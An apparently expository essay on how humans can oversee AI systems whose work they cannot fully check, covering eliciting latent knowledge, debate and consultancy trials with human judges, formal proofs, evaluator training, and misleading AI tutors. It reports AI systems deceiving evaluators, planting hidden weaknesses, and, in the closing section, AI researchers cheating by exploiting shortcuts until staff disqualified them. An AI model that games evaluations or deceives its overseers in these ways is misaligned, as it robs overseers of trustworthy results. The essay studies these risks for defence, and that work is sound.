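Training the reporter to be honest is hard because a reporter that only repeats what people would believe can score just as well. Suppose the vault system can corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting an obscure fact about transistors. Evaluators who have not learned this fact will label the false video as real, and training will favour a reporter that repeats their mistake.

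The Center therefore considered having AI teach people such facts first, but objected that machine training may find the facts with far less computation than any process that can explain them. It also considered searching for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the most predictive picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so people who adopted it could predict the video and still not know whether the diamond was safe. The Center suggests that people might work out the correspondence in "a mere few years", much faster than they could have discovered the picture themselves, but it does not expect them to have that long.

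These arguments concern the worst case. The Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". With less advanced systems, evaluators might understand any one piece of work given enough time, but have far too many pieces to study. Methods that save time would then be useful even if they didn't teach evaluators anything.

### When checking is easier than producing

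People can often check work that they could not have produced. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, treats this as a general principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a football match, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Leike also cites NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and reviewers spend about 12 hours in total assessing it, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

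That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Twelve hours of checking was enough only because the reviewers had already spent years learning the field. Skilled non-experts, who lacked that kind of training, did badly on *GPQA*'s science questions.

Leike lists exceptions to his principle. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot check the contents without a laboratory. If evaluators are afraid to run a program because it might contain a trap, rewriting it may be easier than reviewing it. A malicious system could also plant a hidden weakness in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and an evaluator who did not know this was possible would miss it.

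John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution seems easier than producing one only because people usually think of problems with checkable solutions. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Paul Christiano replied that an evaluator doesn't need such a method and can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Wentworth answered that a deceptive system would look for programs that only seem certain to stop. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says that whether verification is easier than generation underlies much of their disagreement about delegating work to AI.

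Christiano concedes that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but says it is usually easy to confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out. Another participant objects that confirming one flaw does not show that no others remain. An evaluator who approves work needs some reason to believe that none do. Debate is meant to provide that reason, since an opponent who wants to win should point out any serious flaw it can find.

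### What a debate judge still has to know

Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to show how little a judge might need to know. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can count the score once two copies of the program have played on from that move to the end.

Another of their examples shows how debaters can reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to a million and how many there are up to 500,000, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only needs to do simple arithmetic and check whether that number is prime. Alice's best strategy is to give the right total at the start.

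In complexity theory, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle much harder questions. A judge who can quickly check one answer and its supporting evidence can settle questions in a class called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, because they do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They add that only extensive testing can show whether debate works with human judges.

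Two recent trials compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. In both trials, human judges chose between two answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of these 507 judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

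| Trial and form of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both trials, but the judges' final accuracy in the second was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. An adviser assigned to a random side is also a weak comparison, since real users can ask a model for its best answer. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had beaten this kind of open consultation.

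Carro's team also tested whether judges who read a debate about one question could use what they learned to answer a different question on the same topic. For example, a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might help someone who thought such aircraft had never existed to correctly answer a question about a later crash. These judges got 58.4% right, with a confidence interval from 49% to 67%, so the trial doesn't establish that they applied anything from the first debate.

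A developer may get more from untrained judges by combining their verdicts. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not raise accuracy further. Individual judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

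Judges may lack knowledge of the subject, and they may also be swayed by how arguments are presented. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side tried to sway the judge with jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early framing of the evidence. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average. Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. The team had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debate may mislead people less.

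Some of these weaknesses look correctable with training. Only 30% of the participants identified which side had used a trick, and those who did were less likely to vote for that side. Judges whose written reasons focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave reasons. Better judges may simply prefer physical evidence, so the team would need to train randomly chosen people to focus on it to find out whether the training helps. Learning a few habits like this should take much less time than learning a technical field.

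Better judging may not be enough if the gap in ability keeps growing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on four games between AI systems. Debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at a given gap in ability, but every method's success rate fell as the system being overseen grew stronger.

### Breaking an argument into small steps

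The debate about primes works because Bob always knows which half is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is faulty, and the honest debater knows only that the conclusion is false. Challenging a step at random then has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Carro and colleagues cite a later theoretical protocol designed to reduce this problem.

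Human limits also make arguments longer. A statistician could follow the earlier argument about dropout as three familiar patterns, whereas a novice needed twelve steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a more extreme case, in which a computation has a short form that another AI can judge, but the form that people can judge is too long for an AI system to write out. In that case, dividing the work into smaller steps does not remove the need for expertise.

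The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote true and false claims about them. They supported each claim with smaller claims and quotations, while other experts supplied quotations as rebuttals. The judges rated single steps without reading the review, and Ought rejected a claim if any step looked weak.

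With the settings that worked best, this method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and two other reasonable choices gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed sharply about the same step.

Under one of the less favourable settings, Ought examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted. In eight cases the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing, and in eight cases single steps were still too complex. Ought's suggested remedies included smaller steps, clearer instructions, and more training, practice and feedback for the judges. So even a method designed to work without knowledge of the whole text seemed to require judges with some skill at reading arguments.

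### Evidence, routing and work that is easy to check

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, giving evaluators evidence without a verdict improved fact-checking more than the other forms of help did. The evaluator still has to decide whether a quotation supports the claim and whether anything important is missing.

Ought's trial shows how hard the second task can be. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations in which a reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer was using these words to insult adults. Other parts of the review made this fairly clear, for instance by mentioning that one character was a college graduate, but no short quotation did. Evaluators have some protection against selective quotation if they can open the full source and have time to read it.

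A developer can also send people only the items on which an AI judge is unsure. This saves human time but leaves people with the hardest items, where untrained evaluators are least useful. In the broader tests by Xu and colleagues, people did worse than the AI even on the items where it was least confident. This approach also removes the easier items on which evaluators could build skill.

When people review only the items an AI judge is unsure about, they never see its confident errors. If the judge is confident about 9,000 of 10,000 items and right on 98% of those, 180 errors go unreviewed. A random check of 300 confident items would find about six of them, provided the checkers can recognise the errors. That would be enough for the developer to notice a sharp rise in the error rate.

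Christiano's suggestion of sending back unclear programs could also be applied in training, by rewarding a system only for work that evaluators can check. Many websites do something similar when they let users write in a simple formatting language instead of raw HTML, because it is much easier to make sure that the result is harmless. If a system's work were restricted in this way, evaluators would need to learn the permitted form and what it rules out, but not every trick possible outside it.

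Requiring systems to produce work that humans can understand could make them less capable. The Alignment Research Center notes that developers could avoid the vault problem by refusing to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans, but worries that such plans may work so well that somebody will build those systems anyway. Rewarding work for seeming clear may also teach a system to write smoothly about a flawed analysis. Developers would have to compare evaluators' verdicts with known answers to tell whether the writing is clear or merely persuasive.

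### Machine-checked proofs

Formal proof requires people to learn the least about how a result works. As with the Yang–Mills proof, a program checks every inference, and people only have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant.

Even a simple statement can be wrong in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of patients by age, and asks for a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition. The developer must also require that the output contain exactly the same patients as the input.

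Evaluators of formal proofs need to know the definitions and the purpose of the work, which may take months to learn in a specialised field. They can skip the proof, which may be far longer. But nobody has a complete formal statement of a claim like "this treatment is worth its side effects", so there is nothing to prove formally.

### Specialists trained in advance

Every method described so far works better with evaluators who know something about the field, so developers could train a small group of specialists before a system needs their judgement. In the middle case of the previous estimates, learning a bounded technical field takes about four months of full-time training. METR's time horizons now double in roughly the same time, so a developer who starts training only when a new model fails in the field will have its specialists at least one model too late. Designing the course also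 takes time, about three years for the Digital Tutor.

The cost of training is modest. If a field takes 500 hours and trainees earn $60 an hour, 20 specialists would cost $600,000 in pay, plus the cost of the course. The number of judgements could be manageable too. Leike reports that OpenAI needed only about 50,000 human comparisons to train InstructGPT, an early model tuned with human feedback. If specialists spent 20 minutes on each comparison, the total would be:

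50,000 × 20 minutes ≈ 16,700 hours

Twenty people working 1,600 hours a year could finish in just over six months. Newer models may need many more judgements, or much longer ones. Irving and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates, leaving the specialists to judge the rest.

The fields most worth preparing for are those in which mistakes would be serious, no program can check the work, and the basic knowledge changes slowly. Statistics and experimental design fit this description and are useful in many other subjects. In medicine or law, a developer would do better to hire people who already have years of experience and teach them which errors AI systems tend to make. Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Specialists could concentrate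 on the harder parts.

Specialists would also need to keep practising without AI. Reviewing 500 ideas twice a year, at four minutes per review, would take 67 hours, or about 4% of a 1,600-hour working year. They would need to practise on some complete cases too, because reviewing single ideas does not give them practice at combining several in one judgement.

### When the tutor is the system under review

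AI tutors would make this training cheaper, but a tutor built on the system under review could leave out the lesson that would expose that system's mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* acknowledges that AI systems used to improve human understanding might be dangerously misaligned, but sets the problem aside by assuming that they honestly report what they find.

The trial by Rahman and colleagues shows how easily a single adviser can mislead people. In 140 sessions, a judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. Advisers who argued for the right answer were more persuasive, and corrected 75% of the judges who began with the wrong one, but a person who hears only one adviser can't tell whether that adviser is right. Hearing an opposing adviser gives some protection. Among judges with mainstream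 views, 23% of all sessions with a single adviser changed a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates.

These sessions lasted about 11 minutes. A tutor that taught a trainee for months would have more chances to mislead them, though the trainee would also have more chances to notice contradictions.

A developer could have another company's model teach the lessons or check them. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a test of AI judges, warns that an AI rater "may share failure modes" with the judges it assesses, so the rater's agreement with a human does not show that it is independent of those judges. Textbooks and exercises written by people offer a more independent check for settled subjects, but none exist for knowledge that only AI systems have.

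Developers can use planted errors to test evaluators without relying on the tutor's honesty. Leike recommends deliberately making some AI outputs better or worse, then measuring how well people tell the versions apart with different kinds of help. If a trainee catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. If the tutor had taught a false rule, the trainee would score low on the errors that the rule hides.

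When developers test evaluators with planted errors, the test covers only errors that someone thought to plant. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers a similar test with the same limit, in which a person secretly stages a break-in at the vault and then labels what really happened. That person's label is better than an observer's, because the observer might check for three software weaknesses while the person exploits a fourth. But a system that recognized every trick a human could devise would pass this test, and might still hide a trick based on physics that no human knows.

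### Human checks on automated research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a case in which people had to check AI research as the AI produced it. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. The weaker model stood in for human supervisors. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

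score = (strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (best possible result − weak model's result)

Two human researchers scored 0.23 in seven days. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the AI researchers scored 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, tasks they had not used to develop it. Anthropic then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems and found no statistically significant improvement.

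Some of the AIs doing the research cheated. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a task to predict whether code was correct, another ran the code against tests and used the results. Anthropic's staff detected and disqualified these entries.

Anthropic concludes that evaluating research, rather than producing ideas, could become the main bottleneck. Its staff were still able to interpret what the AI systems had done and why, but it warns that later work may become an "alien science" that people struggle to verify. It calls for evaluations that the AI systems cannot tamper with, and for people to inspect the methods as well as the results.

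People can test a method on new data without understanding it, and such tests showed that the best method did not work everywhere. These tests might not have caught the cheating, because picking the most common answer would probably have scored well on new mathematics problems too. A reviewer had to look at the method and know that the experiment was about learning from a weaker supervisor to reject it.
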